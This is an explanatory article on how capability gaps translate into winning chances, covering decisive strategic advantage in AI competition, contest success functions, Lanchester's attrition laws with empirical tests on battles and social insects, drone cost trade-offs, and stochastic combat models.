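# From Capability Gaps to Victory: Force Ratios, Contest Success Functions and Rating Models

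## What a capability gap is, and how steeply it can turn into victory

A capability gap is a difference in strength between two competing sides, such as armies, firms, chess players or countries developing artificial intelligence. Military analysts, economists and the designers of chess ratings have each written formulas that convert such a gap into a chance of winning. The formulas differ enormously in how much a small gap affects that chance. A side that is 10% stronger wins about 52% of contests under some formulas and all of them under others.

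In debates about AI, the question matters because of "decisive strategic advantage", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his definition, which amounts to a lead in technology and other relevant areas large enough to achieve "complete world domination". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task.) *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on the geopolitics of powerful AI, adds permanence to the definition, so the holder must be able to get its way across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely.

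People who accept the definition still disagree about how large a lead is needed to win. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect even a small lead to become insurmountable once AI systems carry out AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner is one adherent. In his essay *The free world must prevail*, he says superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and he thinks a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if progress suddenly accelerates. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one step ahead is enough. They think the leader may have to reach something like capability level 30 while everyone else is still at level 15.

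### Ratio, difference, rating

"Gap" has at least three meanings, and converting one into another requires further assumptions. If one army has 110 tanks and the other has 100, the gap is 1.1 as a ratio and 10 tanks as a difference. Increasing the armies to 1,100 and 1,000 tanks preserves the ratio but makes the difference ten times as large, while increasing them to 1,010 and 1,000 preserves the difference but reduces the ratio to 1.01. Which of these larger battles is equivalent to the original depends on how fighting works. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares two rival families of formula, the ratio form and the difference form.

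Elo ratings, used in chess, are calculated from past results, so a rating gap translates directly into an expected score. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 90%. A count of tanks is available before the battle but doesn't measure how much the tanks are worth in it. Ratings are harder to obtain, especially for countries. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) applies the Elo scale to nations at war, putting Germany about 400 points above Poland in 1939 and the Axis powers about 300 points below the rest of the world combined in 1941. On the standard scale, a 300-point gap gives the favourite roughly an 85% chance. These ratings are one writer's guesses about history, since countries fight too few wars, against too few opponents, for anyone to fit ratings to them as a chess federation does for players.

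### What counts as winning

The narrowest kind of win is a single engagement: a dogfight, a game, an afternoon's battle. A war contains many engagements, so the same capability gap can give a side a modest edge in each one and a substantial edge in the war. Suppose one side has a 52.4% chance of winning each engagement, the engagements are independent, and whoever wins the majority of 101 engagements wins the war. That side then wins the war about 68% of the time. Real engagements are far from independent, since the losses from one battle carry over into the next, so this example shows only the direction of the effect.

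Winning can also mean taking the larger share. Hirshleifer pointed out that the output of one formula can stand for either the probability of taking the whole prize or the fraction of the prize that each side takes. A firm with 52% of a market is slightly ahead of its rival, whereas a firm with a 52% chance of owning the entire market has a 48% chance of getting nothing. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a summary of a modelling report on AI competition, defines victory in terms of shares. The leader wins when its income reaches 100 times the follower's and the gap is still widening, which would leave the follower with about 1% of their joint income. The report's model tracks income but not military power, so a country could lose by this measure and still have a nuclear arsenal.

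Decisive strategic advantage goes beyond all of these. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that domination may be a much higher bar than the power to destroy, since the dominant side may also have to be safe from every present and future attack. Two nuclear powers, for example, can each destroy the other without either being dominant. Sources also disagree about whether having the advantage requires being willing to use it. Bostrom separates having the advantage from using it. The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* requires "plausible political will" as well as the ability to halt every rival's technological progress, on the ground that a weapon its owner would never use can hardly count as decisive. On that definition, a bioweapon that kills nearly everyone might give the advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy.

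### A yardstick

Economists have a name for any formula that takes what both sides bring to a contest and returns each side's chance of winning: a contest success function. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, ask little of one. The two chances must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 (this ignores draws), and a side's chance must rise with its own strength and fall with its opponent's. A great many curves pass that test. The one that economists of conflict use most also makes a convenient yardstick for the rest:

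p = r^m / (1 + r^m)

Here p is one side's chance of winning, and r is the strength ratio, its own strength divided by its rival's. The decisiveness exponent, m, determines how much a strength advantage raises that chance. The odds of winning equal the strength ratio raised to the power m, so a side with twice its rival's strength has odds of 2 to 1 when m is 1, and 4 to 1 when m is 2. Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance whatever the value of m.

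Hirshleifer called the exponent m the "mass effect parameter". *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (De Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which simulates agents that can cooperate, cheat or fight their neighbours on a grid, calls it the technology parameter. Jia and Skaperdas connect it with noise, which is probably the most useful way to think of it. When weather, blunders and luck outweigh the difference between the sides, m is low. As m falls towards zero, strength stops affecting who wins. As m grows without limit, the stronger side's victory becomes certain, however slight its edge.

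Most real contests presumably fall somewhere between those extremes, and the range is wide. A 10% edge (r = 1.1) gives odds of 1.1 to 1 with an exponent of 1, and about 117 to 1 with an exponent of 50.

| Exponent m | Chance of winning with a 10% edge | Chance of winning with a 2:1 edge | Strength ratio needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 67% | 9 to 1 |
| 2 | 55% | 80% | 3 to 1 |
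| 10 | 72% | 99.9% | 1.25 to 1 |
| 50 | 99% | over 99.99% | 1.04 to 1 |

At an exponent of 1, a side with twice its rival's strength still loses one contest in three. At an exponent of 10, it almost never loses, though a side with only a 10% edge still loses more than a quarter of the time. The last column shows the strength ratio needed for a 90% chance of winning, which is closer to what a government or a company would want to know. Ninety per cent may be too low a standard for "decisive", given what losing would mean. To raise the chance to 99% at an exponent of 2, the leader needs a ratio of about 10 to 1.

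Some models of AI conflict are infinitely steep. In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine a first powerful AI system that attacks a second. The attack succeeds if preparing it takes less time than the second system's lag plus the time the second system needs to build a defence. Otherwise it fails, and chance plays no part. Their forecasts are still probabilities, because nobody knows those times in advance. If the lag averages 15 units of time, the attack 30 and the defence 3, with some spread around each, the attack has about a 0.3% chance of success. A smooth curve can therefore describe a forecaster's ignorance as well as luck on the battlefield, and a contest that looks all-or-nothing with perfect information may look much less steep without it.

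### Why people with the same facts disagree

Two people can agree on who leads in AI and by how much, yet reach opposite conclusions because one assumes a high exponent m and the other a low one, often without either stating it. Claiming that "a small lead will be decisive" amounts to claiming that m is large, and it requires evidence that m is large.

The effect of an exponent, however, depends on what the strength ratio r measures. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the United States had roughly ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and, in 2024, drew $109 billion of private AI investment to China's $9.3 billion, but that neither advantage had produced a durable gap in capability. So r was about 10 for computing infrastructure, about 12 for private investment, and much nearer to 1 for model capability. At an exponent of 1, the first two ratios give the United States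 a better than 90% chance of winning, while the third gives it a chance not far from even.

Differences in unit and exponent can also cancel out. Suppose that ten times the computing power made a country's models 26% better. An exponent of 1 applied to computing power and an exponent of 10 applied to model quality would then both give odds of about 10 to 1. Two analysts could therefore make the same prediction even if one called the contest noisy and the other called it very sensitive to small advantages.

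Some measures of AI capability do not supply a ratio. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's levels only rank capability, so level 30 is not necessarily twice as strong as level 15. A lead in months is awkward too. Kokotajlo's 2019 essay argued that a technological lead of 30 years would have been enough to take over the world during the industrial era, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in an AI transition 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo later retracted a key step in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* because it had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. The correction uses the example of two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, representing discoveries that everyone can read, the time gap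 shrinks.

The same essay compares a project that has 100 secret ideas with one that has 10. Counting only secrets, the ratio is 10. If both projects can also use 1,000 public ideas, the ratio falls to 1,100 to 1,010, or about 1.09. With an exponent of 1, the public ideas reduce the leader's chance of winning from 91% to 52%.

People usually state an AI lead relative to the nearest competitor, but world domination means beating everybody. In a note to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A higher exponent favours the stronger side, so it hurts a leader whose rivals are stronger when combined. If a leader has strength 110 and faces four rivals with 100 each, then at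 an exponent of 10 it beats any one of them 72% of the time. If all four combine and their strengths simply add, the ratio falls to 0.275 and the leader's chance drops below one in 100,000. At an exponent of 2, its chance against the coalition would be 7%.

The yardstick also assumes that both strengths are settled and both sides are committed to fighting, neither of which always holds. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the example of the early Cold War, when the United States alone had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Senior officers urged a preventive war, but Eisenhower recoiled from the expected deaths. A lead can also grow while the follower hesitates. In the simulations behind *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a countermeasure that works when the leader's income is twice the follower's may fail when it is five or ten times as large. The follower can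 instead try to remove the lead by theft or sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies cannot at present stop a determined state from stealing their models, and that a country about to fall under a rival's domination would have strong reasons to sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres. If a state steals a model and can run and improve it as well as its owner, a 2:1 gap in model quality returns to about 1:1, where the exponent makes no difference.

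## Lanchester's laws: how numbers and quality trade off

The yardstick formula uses a single strength ratio, but one army may have more soldiers while the other has better rifles. Lanchester's laws combine numbers and quality (the effectiveness of one unit) into one measure of strength by modeling how each side wears the other down from moment to moment in a battle. The number of ordinary units that equal one good unit depends on how the two sides fight.

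Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, published the better known of the two laws in the journal *Engineering* on 2 October 1914 and included it in his 1916 book *Aircraft in Warfare*. A Russian, M. Osipov, published the same equations in a military journal between June and October 1915. Robert Helmbold and Allan Rehm, who translated Osipov's articles in 1995 as *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties*, could not discover who he was, but they concluded from the text that he had not seen Lanchester's work. Two American naval officers had come close earlier. Jehu Chase wrote a staff paper in 1902 that stayed classified for seventy years, and a 1905 essay by Bradley Fiske contained a discrete-step version of the idea.

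### Aimed fire: the square law

Suppose side A has A units and side B has B units. Each of A's units disables α enemy units per hour, and each of B's disables β. If everyone can see and shoot at any enemy, the rate at which a side loses units depends only on how many enemies are shooting:

dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A's numbers change, and the minus sign means they fall. If A has 1,000 units, B has 900, and each unit disables 0.1 enemies per hour, then in the first hour A disables about 100 and B about 90, which leaves 910 against 800. In the second hour the losses are about 91 for B and 80 for A, which leaves 830 against 709. The force ratio rises from 1.11 to 1.14 and then to 1.17. The smaller side shrinks faster in proportion to its size, so it returns less and less fire, and the larger side's advantage grows.

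A little algebra gives the final result without going hour by hour. Multiply the first equation by αA and the second by βB:

αA × dA/dt = −αβAB

βB × dB/dt = −αβAB

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal. The difference between them, which is zero, is half the rate at which αA² − βB² changes. So that quantity never changes during the battle:

αA² − βB² = constant

Under Lanchester's square law, a side's fighting strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers, and the side with more strength at the start wins. When B reaches zero, A has √(A₀² − (β/α)B₀²) units left, where A₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers and α and β are the qualities of A and B. If 1,000 units fight 900 of equal quality, the larger side has √190,000, or about 436, units left, so it loses about 564 while destroying all 900.

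Numbers count twice because an extra unit adds to its own side's fire and spreads the enemy's fire over one more target, while a better weapon only adds fire. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with 1,000 rifles against 200 machine guns, each with 25 times the firepower of a rifle. The machine guns have five times the rifles' total firepower, but five rifles can fire at each machine gun. Each machine gun therefore lasts a fifth as long as a rifle would against equal numbers of rifles, and does five times a rifle's damage before it is destroyed, not 25 times. The two sides are equally strong, since 25 × 200² = 1,000².

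A side outnumbered N to 1 therefore needs units N² times as effective to match its opponent. If it is outnumbered three to one, its units must be nine times as effective, and if it is outnumbered ten to one, they must be a hundred times as effective.

A small edge in quality is easy to cancel with numbers. If both sides have 1,000 units and A's are 10% better, A wins with about 30% of its force intact. B can restore equality with about 5% more units, because strength grows with the square of numbers and 1.049² is about 1.1.

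### Unaimed fire and duels: the linear law

An artillery crew shelling a wood can't aim at individual soldiers. The same number of shells hits more people when the wood holds more people, so a side's losses now depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

dA/dt = −βAB

dB/dt = −αAB

Dividing one equation by the other cancels AB and leaves dA/dB = β/α. However the numbers stand, A loses β/α units for each enemy unit it destroys. This gives the linear law:

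αA − βB = constant

Atkinson, Kress and MacKay (2021), in *Targeting, Deployment and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements*, point out that α and β have changed meaning here. They are now kill rates per attacker and per enemy present, so a figure for quality from one pair of equations must be converted before it is used in the other.

The linear law also holds when units fight one against one, as in a narrow pass where the larger army's surplus soldiers must wait. Both sides then lose units in proportion to the number of duels under way, and that number cancels just as AB did. In either case, 1,000 against 900 at equal quality leaves 100 survivors. Numbers and quality count equally under this law, so a side outnumbered three to one needs units only three times as good.

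| Starting forces | Winner's survivors, square law | Winner's survivors, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 against 999, equal quality | 45 | 1 |
| 1,000 against 900, equal quality | 436 | 100 |
| 1,000 against 500, equal quality | 866 | 500 |
| 1,000 against 1,000, winner 10% better | 302 | 91 |

Lanchester worked out a case in which changing the law changes the winner. A hundred machine-gunners, each worth 16 riflemen, face 1,200 riflemen. At long range both sides can only fire at an area, so the linear law applies and the machine-gunners are stronger, by 1,600 to 1,200. If the riflemen advance until both sides can aim at individuals, and lose half their number on the way, the square law applies and the remaining 600 are stronger, by 360,000 to 160,000, so on these assumptions they are right to advance despite the losses.

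### What a certain victory is worth

Neither law contains any luck. The side with more strength wins every time, even at 1,000 against 999. In terms of the yardstick, both laws have an infinite decisiveness exponent. It is easy to confuse the 2 in the square law with a decisiveness exponent of 2, but squaring the numbers only gives the strength ratio, so 1,000 against 900 is a ratio of about 1.23. (Adding chance to the equations makes the result between near-equal sides uncertain.)

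Under the square law, an army of 1,000 is certain to beat an army of 999, but it ends with only 45 units and is in no condition to fight a third army. Lanchester's example was an army of 50,000 that fights one of 40,000 and then one of 30,000. All three armies are wiped out, because 50,000² = 40,000² + 30,000². If the two smaller armies join up first, their combined strength is nearly twice that of the larger one (70,000² against 50,000²).

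The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of a leader at 110 facing four rivals at 100 each, if those figures count units of equal quality. Under the square law, the leader's 10% advantage ensures that it beats the first rival, but it has only 46 units left and loses to the second. It would need more than 200 units to beat all four in succession and more than 400 to beat them all together.

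A side with a narrower advantage in numbers also takes longer to destroy its enemy. If each unit disables 0.1 enemies per hour, 1,000 units need about five and a half hours to destroy 500, but nearly fifteen to destroy 900. Few armies keep fighting that long. Osipov estimated from past battles that a side gives up after losing about 20% of its troops, although Helmbold and Rehm warn that later research has discredited any fixed breaking point. Taking 20% as an illustration, the side with 900 units reaches it after about two hours, when its opponent has lost about 16%. The stronger side still wins, but it has 842 units left to the enemy's 720, and the enemy can fight again. A fight to the end would have left it with 436 units and the enemy with none.

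### Hidden targets, narrow roads and limited patience

The square law assumes that every unit is in action from the start, quickly finds a live enemy and knows when it has disabled one. It also assumes that kill rates stay constant, no reinforcements arrive and the loser fights to the last. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* sets out three objections from the defence analyst Joshua Epstein. An army in the equations can't withdraw to cut its losses, so it also can't trade ground for time. The equations also leave out crowding, so doubling the force ratio doubles the number of enemies killed per friendly loss, however large the ratio already is.

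Atkinson and colleagues worked out what happens when some of these conditions fail. In their first case, one side can't tell live targets from wrecks, so it wastes more and more fire as the battle goes on. The square law still applies, rather than the linear law, but that side is at a disadvantage. If its opponent aims perfectly, it must double its kill rate or field about 41% more units to compensate. Partial information recovers most of the loss. By their formula, a side that directs half its fire only at live targets and scatters the rest needs a kill rate 23% higher.

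The second case is a force that can't bring all its units into action at once. If only half can deploy at a time, with replacements stepping forward as units fall, the force needs a kill rate a third higher than it would in the open. A real example comes from Ein-A-Tinna in Lebanon in 1982, when an Israeli battalion of 30 tanks, moving in single file on a mountain road, ran into about six Syrian tanks. Only the leading Israeli tank could fire. The Syrians hit the first three in turn, and the battalion commander withdrew.

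By Lanchester's equations, those numbers imply that if the tanks were equally good and both sides aimed perfectly, the Israelis would have won by pressing on, losing 18 of their 30 tanks. If they couldn't distinguish live Syrian tanks from burning ones, they would have needed more than 36 tanks to win, and would have lost. So they may have retreated as much because they were unwilling to accept the losses as because they couldn't win.

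Atkinson and colleagues also added a third factor, willingness to take losses. They considered a force that can deploy only a third of its units, can't identify live targets and withdraws once only a quarter of its units remain. Such a force must be about four times as effective as an opponent with none of these handicaps, or twice as numerous. They found that extra units and better weapons generally help more than better targeting or more room to deploy, unless targeting or room is poor to begin with. A force that faces aimed fire and can deploy no more than half its units gains more by getting more of its existing units into the fight than by adding to its reserves.

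Seymour Deitchman's 1962 model of guerrilla war combines both laws. Guerrillas in hiding aim at soldiers in the open, while the soldiers fire into the area where they think the guerrillas are. Epstein thought this variant "may well be the most plausible" of all those built on Lanchester's equations. If the soldiers know the guerrillas' positions at the start but can't tell which ones they have already hit, guerrillas outnumbered ten to one need 50 times the soldiers' quality, which is half of what the square law requires but still hopeless. But if ten guerrillas hide among 500 possible positions, only one shot in fifty at first goes to an occupied one. The ten are then a match for a hundred soldiers with equally good weapons, according to the formula that Atkinson and colleagues give for this case.

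### Tests on battles and animals

Osipov was the first to test the square law against history. He found that an exponent of 1.5 fitted the opening strengths and casualties of past battles better than 2. He compared only those two values, so the result doesn't rule out a lower exponent. With an exponent of 1.5, the winner of a battle of 1,000 against 900 would have about 278 survivors, and a side outnumbered three to one would need about 5.2 times its opponent's quality, compared with nine times under the square law.

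Later work on human battles has not supported the square law. Lucas and Turkes (2004) fitted Lanchester's equations to daily data from two Second World War battles, Kursk (1943) and the Ardennes (1944). The square and linear laws did about equally well, and neither fitted well with constant kill rates. Daily totals for a whole front mix aimed fire, shelling, retreats and quiet sectors, so this is a fair test of whether the equations can forecast a large battle from its force ratio, but a weak test of what happens when two groups shoot at each other in the open. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, concluded that data from human warfare generally fail to support the square law even where troops could concentrate their attacks.

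Ants and termites fight to the death in large groups, so biologists can run experiments that military historians can't. In the 1990s they took up Lanchester's laws to explain why some ant species rely on masses of small workers. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons gave two reasons to doubt that numbers matter as much among animals as the square law requires. Unlike a rifle, stronger jaws can help an ant defend itself as well as kill, so quality directly lowers the ant's own death rate. Space around one ant is also limited, so a tenth attacker adds less than the second did.

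Under the square law, a group outnumbered four to one needs fighters 16 times as good. The requirement falls to about 7.4 times with the formula in *Fights Among Ants and Other Social Animals*, in which attackers reach half their maximum killing rate when they outnumber the enemy three to one. If the linear law holds and quality protects a fighter as much as it harms the enemy, twice the quality is enough.

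Plowes and Adams published the first quantitative animal test in 2005. They pitted groups of fire ants against each other in different ratios and counted the dead. Group strength rose roughly in proportion to numbers, as in the linear law, rather than to their square. *Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat* describes a separate fire ant experiment in which colonies of equal total weight, some with many small workers and some with fewer large ones, fought in open arenas and in tubes. Among the colonies of small workers, neither the type of arena nor the size of the competitor had a significant effect on deaths, although the square law implies that these colonies should do better in the open.

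Clifton, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite*, staged 27 battles between termite workers in small dishes, with starting numbers of 40 against 10, 25 against 25 or 10 against 40. At equal quality, the square law predicts that 40 termites will kill all 10 opponents and lose about one, while the linear law predicts a loss of 10. The larger group had an advantage, but a smaller one than the square law predicts. Individual termites killed more effectively when nestmates were nearby, which gives a large group an extra advantage, but video recordings did not show the mechanism that Lanchester had in mind.

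Terrain is the easiest of Lanchester's conditions to manipulate, and the results there are more favourable to his theory. In *Ant warfare* (2023), Lymbery, Webber and Didham describe the experiments behind their paper *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* (2023). They first used the video game *Age of Empires II*, pitting a small army of strong infantry, the Teutonic Knights, against growing numbers of weaker Two-Handed Swordsmen. The knights could defeat up to 50 swordsmen on an open map, while nine knights could defeat up to 70 on a map where strips of water funnelled the attackers.

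The water shifted the contest in the predicted direction, but only a small part of the way from the square law to the linear law. If nine knights are an even match for 50 swordsmen under the square law, each knight is worth about 31 swordsmen, and nine knights should be a match for nearly 280 in pure one-to-one combat.

The team then put 20 Australian meat ants, which always beat the much smaller Argentine ants in single combat, into plastic containers with up to 200 Argentine ants. Some containers had narrow wooden strips glued to the floor, and fewer meat ants died in those than in the bare ones. According to ZME Science, the meat ants won at every ratio, and their losses rose with the number of enemies. The experiment therefore did not reach the ratio at which the sides are equal, so it can't show whether a side's strength rises with the square of its numbers or with some lower power.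 It does support the claim that numbers matter more, relative to quality, on open ground than among obstacles.

Coordination problems can offset some of the advantage of larger numbers. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* reviewed quantitative studies of conflicts between animal groups and found that the larger group usually wins, with few exceptions. One exception was a population of vervet monkeys in which bigger groups spread out over more ground, and more dispersed groups were less likely to win.

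### Cheap drones and the price of quality

The trade-off between numbers and quality is now a practical question for drone buyers. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a January 2026 RAND Corporation report by Burdette and colleagues, examines quantity versus quality as one of four competitions that AI might alter. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes an example from the report in which one side launches 950 drones that are cheaper and individually worse than the enemy's, and wins every time under Lanchester's model.

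Under the square law, 950 drones beat 500 superior ones as long as the superior drones are less than 3.6 times as effective. Against 300, the limit is about ten times. In the Second World War, the German Me 262 jet was much faster than the American P-51 Mustang, but there were far fewer of them. By the same law, jets outnumbered ten to one would have needed to be a hundred times as effective to match the Mustangs, far more than any advantage in speed could provide.

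Some modern aircraft may be good enough to defeat larger forces. The Strategist's *Geek of the week*, an article on Lanchester, cites an earlier RAND model of an air war over the Taiwan Strait in which American fighters had an advantage over Chinese ones ranging from about 2.5 to 1 for the F/A-18 to 27 to 1 for the F-22. If those figures measure quality in Lanchester's sense, a force of F-22s could face up to 5.2 times its own numbers before losing, and a force of F/A-18s about 1.6 times.

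On a fixed budget, doubling the price of a drone halves the number a country can buy. Under the square law, the more expensive drone must be four times as effective to be worth the money, while under the linear law it need only be twice as effective. A country with slightly better AI can use it to make its drones more effective or cheaper. Software that makes each drone 10% more effective raises the fleet's strength by 10%. Software that makes each drone 10% cheaper lets the country buy 11% more drones, which under the square law raises the fleet's strength by 23%.

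The RAND report tends to favour numbers over quality. It recommends that the American military look for uses of AI that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". The need for human attention to each machine has limited how many a force can operate at once, and AI could supply mass by removing that need.

The argument for cheap swarms, however, assumes open ground and good aim, and the animal and historical evidence suggests that fighting strength usually grows more slowly than the square of numbers. A swarm would also have to find its targets, avoid wasting shots on wrecks and bring most of its drones within range at the same time. Under the formulas of Atkinson and colleagues, a swarm of 950 drones that can't tell live targets from dead ones and can deploy only a quarter of its number at once fights about as well as 444 drones without those limits.

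## How chance changes the attrition result

Lanchester's laws treat losses as a smooth flow, so under them an army of 1,000 always beats an army of 999. Real casualties happen one at a time, and chance affects which side takes the next one. When the model includes this, the army of 1,000 beats the army of 999 only about 51.5% of the time, though it still beats an army of 900 more than 99.9% of the time.

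### One casualty at a time

The random version of the square law keeps the numbers A and B and the qualities α and β. Side A still disables enemies at the rate αA and side B at the rate βB, so the next casualty falls on side B with probability

αA / (αA + βB)

and otherwise on side A. The battle goes on until one side has nobody left. At 21 against 19 and equal quality, the next casualty falls on the smaller side 52.5% of the time.

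Brown's 1963 paper *Theory of Combat* turned this rule into a recipe for the chance of winning. If P(A, B) is side A's chance of winning from the current numbers, and q is the probability that the next casualty falls on side B, then

P(A, B) = q × P(A, B − 1) + (1 − q) × P(A − 1, B)

The calculation starts with battles that are already over, where a side's chance of winning is 1 or 0, and works up to larger ones. If the units are of equal quality, each side has a 50% chance in a fight of one against one. In a fight of two against one, the larger side has a 2/3 chance of inflicting the first loss, which wins the battle. Otherwise the fight becomes one against one, which it wins half the time, so its total chance is 2/3 + 1/6, or about 83%. The same method gives the larger side 96% for three against one and 77.5% for three against two. Brown found exact solutions for both of Lanchester's laws,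 and *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) simplifies the derivations that followed.

Mathematicians call the equal-quality case the OK Corral model, after the gunfight. Williams and McIlroy (1998), in *The OK Corral and the Power of the Law*, imagined two lines of gunmen, each "a hopeless shot", who keep firing until one line is gone. In Kuba's (2010) description of the process, in *On Sampling without replacement and OK-Corral urn models*, a randomly chosen survivor shoots one member of the other group at each step. The shooter is more likely to come from the larger group, which gives the same probabilities as before.

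### Why large armies leave less to luck

The recipe is slow for large armies, but the result can be approximated by tracking A² − B². Under the deterministic square law at equal quality, this quantity never changes. With chance, a casualty on side B raises it by 2B − 1, and a casualty on side A lowers it by 2A − 1. At 21 against 19, it starts at 80, and the first casualty moves it to 117 or 39. The upward step is slightly smaller but slightly more likely, so the average change is almost zero.

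The wandering still adds up. Williams and McIlroy estimated the variance of each step (its average squared deviation) as roughly the square of the number of people still standing. If N is the average starting size of the two armies, that number begins at 2N and falls by one with each casualty. Adding up the squares from 2N down to zero gives about (2N)³/3, or 8N³/3. The sum of many small random steps roughly follows a bell curve, so the final value of A² − B² is spread around its starting value with a standard deviation of √(8N³/3). Side A wins if the final value is positive:

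P(A wins) ≈ Φ((A² − B²) / √(8N³/3))

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Kingman (1999), in *Martingales in the OK Corral*, proved that this is the correct limit for large, closely matched sides. His version looks different but is algebraically the same:

P(A wins) ≈ Φ(√3 × (A − B) / √(A + B))

The approximation also works well for tiny battles. It gives the larger side a 78% chance of winning at three against two, where the exact answer is 77.5%, and 77.0% at 12 against 10, where the exact answer is 76.8%.

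In Kingman's form, if both armies grow a hundredfold, the larger side's lead in units also grows a hundredfold, but the square root that divides it grows only tenfold. The same percentage edge therefore matters much more in a big battle. Under the linear law at equal quality, each casualty is equally likely to fall on either side whatever the numbers, and the approximation is the same without the √3.

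| Starting forces, equal quality | Larger side wins, linear law | Larger side wins, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 21 against 19 | 63% | 71% |
| 105 against 95 | 76% | 89% |
| 1,050 against 950 | 98.7% | over 99.9% |

All three rows have the same force ratio, about 1.1. For the yardstick formula, with r as the force ratio, to match the square-law results, the decisiveness exponent must be about 9 in the first row, 21 in the second and nearly 100 in the third. So no single exponent fits all three rows, even though the way of fighting stays the same. For small gaps, the exponent is roughly twice the square root of the average army size.

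An edge in quality also becomes safer with scale, though more slowly. The same reasoning for unequal qualities gives a chance of

Φ((αA² − βB²) / √(4(α²A³ + β²B³)/3))

If two sides have equal numbers of units but one side's are 10% better, that side wins about 60% of battles with 20 units a side, 72% with 100 and 97% with 1,000.

Chance also changes how many people survive. When two groups of 8,192 meet, they wipe each other out under the deterministic law, but Williams and McIlroy calculated that the winner has 904 survivors on average. One side gets ahead by luck, and the square law then enlarges its lead. The average number of survivors in an even fight grows as the three-quarter power of the starting size. Kingman (2002) later proved this in a more general form in *Stochastic aspects of Lanchester's theory of warfare*. When 8,320 fight 8,064, an edge of 3%, the average is 2,024 survivors,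 close to the deterministic 2,048. By Kingman's formula, the larger side wins that battle more than 99.9% of the time.

For large armies, the deterministic laws therefore summarize this random model well unless the sides are almost equal. Hausken and Moxnes (2000) used a related model to study the Ardennes campaign of December 1944 and also found that random and Lanchester-style equations agree for large groups but diverge for small ones.

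### A series of rounds

The same thing happens in any long series of independent rounds, such as the war of 101 engagements described earlier. A favourite with a 55% chance of winning each round wins about 63% of 11-round series, 84% of 101-round series and 99.9% of 1,001-round series.

A battle under the linear law between armies of equal size is this kind of series. If each army has 51 units and one side's units are 22% better, each casualty has a 55% chance of being on the weaker side. The first side to disable 51 enemies wins, as in a best-of-101 series, so the better side wins 84% of the time.

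The Marquis de Condorcet applied the idea to voting in 1785. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and they err independently, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) traces this to the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent trials settles near its expected value. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a formula for the number of trials needed, which rises with the inverse square of the edge. A favourite with a 52.5% chance of winning each round has half the edge of one with 55%, so it needs about four times as many rounds to be equally likely to win the series. A favourite with a 51% chance needs about 25 times as many rounds as one with 55%, or about 2,500 rounds to win 84% of series.

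### When every engagement shares the same luck

All of these results assume that chance acts independently on each casualty or round. Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, list weather, errors of judgment, equipment failures and intelligence among the sources of chance in war. Several of these affect a whole army at once. A jammed rifle affects one soldier, but a design fault in the rifle, a leaked plan or a flaw in shared software affects everybody who depends on it.

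Suppose the favourite's plan is good half the time and bad half the time. It wins 70% of rounds with the good plan and 40% with the bad one, so its chance of winning a single round is still 55%. In a 1,001-round series, it almost always wins with the good plan and almost always loses with the bad one. That gives it about a 50% chance of winning the series, slightly lower than its chance of winning a single round.

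Aksu proves in general that, as the number of trials grows, the favourite's chance of losing approaches the probability that the shared conditions push its chance of winning each trial below 50%. If the conditions never do that, the favourite's chance of winning the series still approaches certainty, but correlation means this takes more trials. For example, a favourite that wins 59% of rounds on good days and 51% on bad ones wins about 87% of 1,001-round series and 99% of 10,001-round series.

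Aksu also gives a way to count how many independent trials a correlated set is worth. If γ is the correlation between any two of n trials, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

which can never exceed 1/γ. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand trials give results about as spread out as those of ten independent ones. Even weaker correlation can matter a great deal. If the favourite wins 60% of rounds under conditions that hold three times in four, and 40% otherwise, the correlation is only 0.03, yet its chance of winning a long series never rises above about 75%. The record of a single war can't reveal this, because all its engagements take place under the same conditions.

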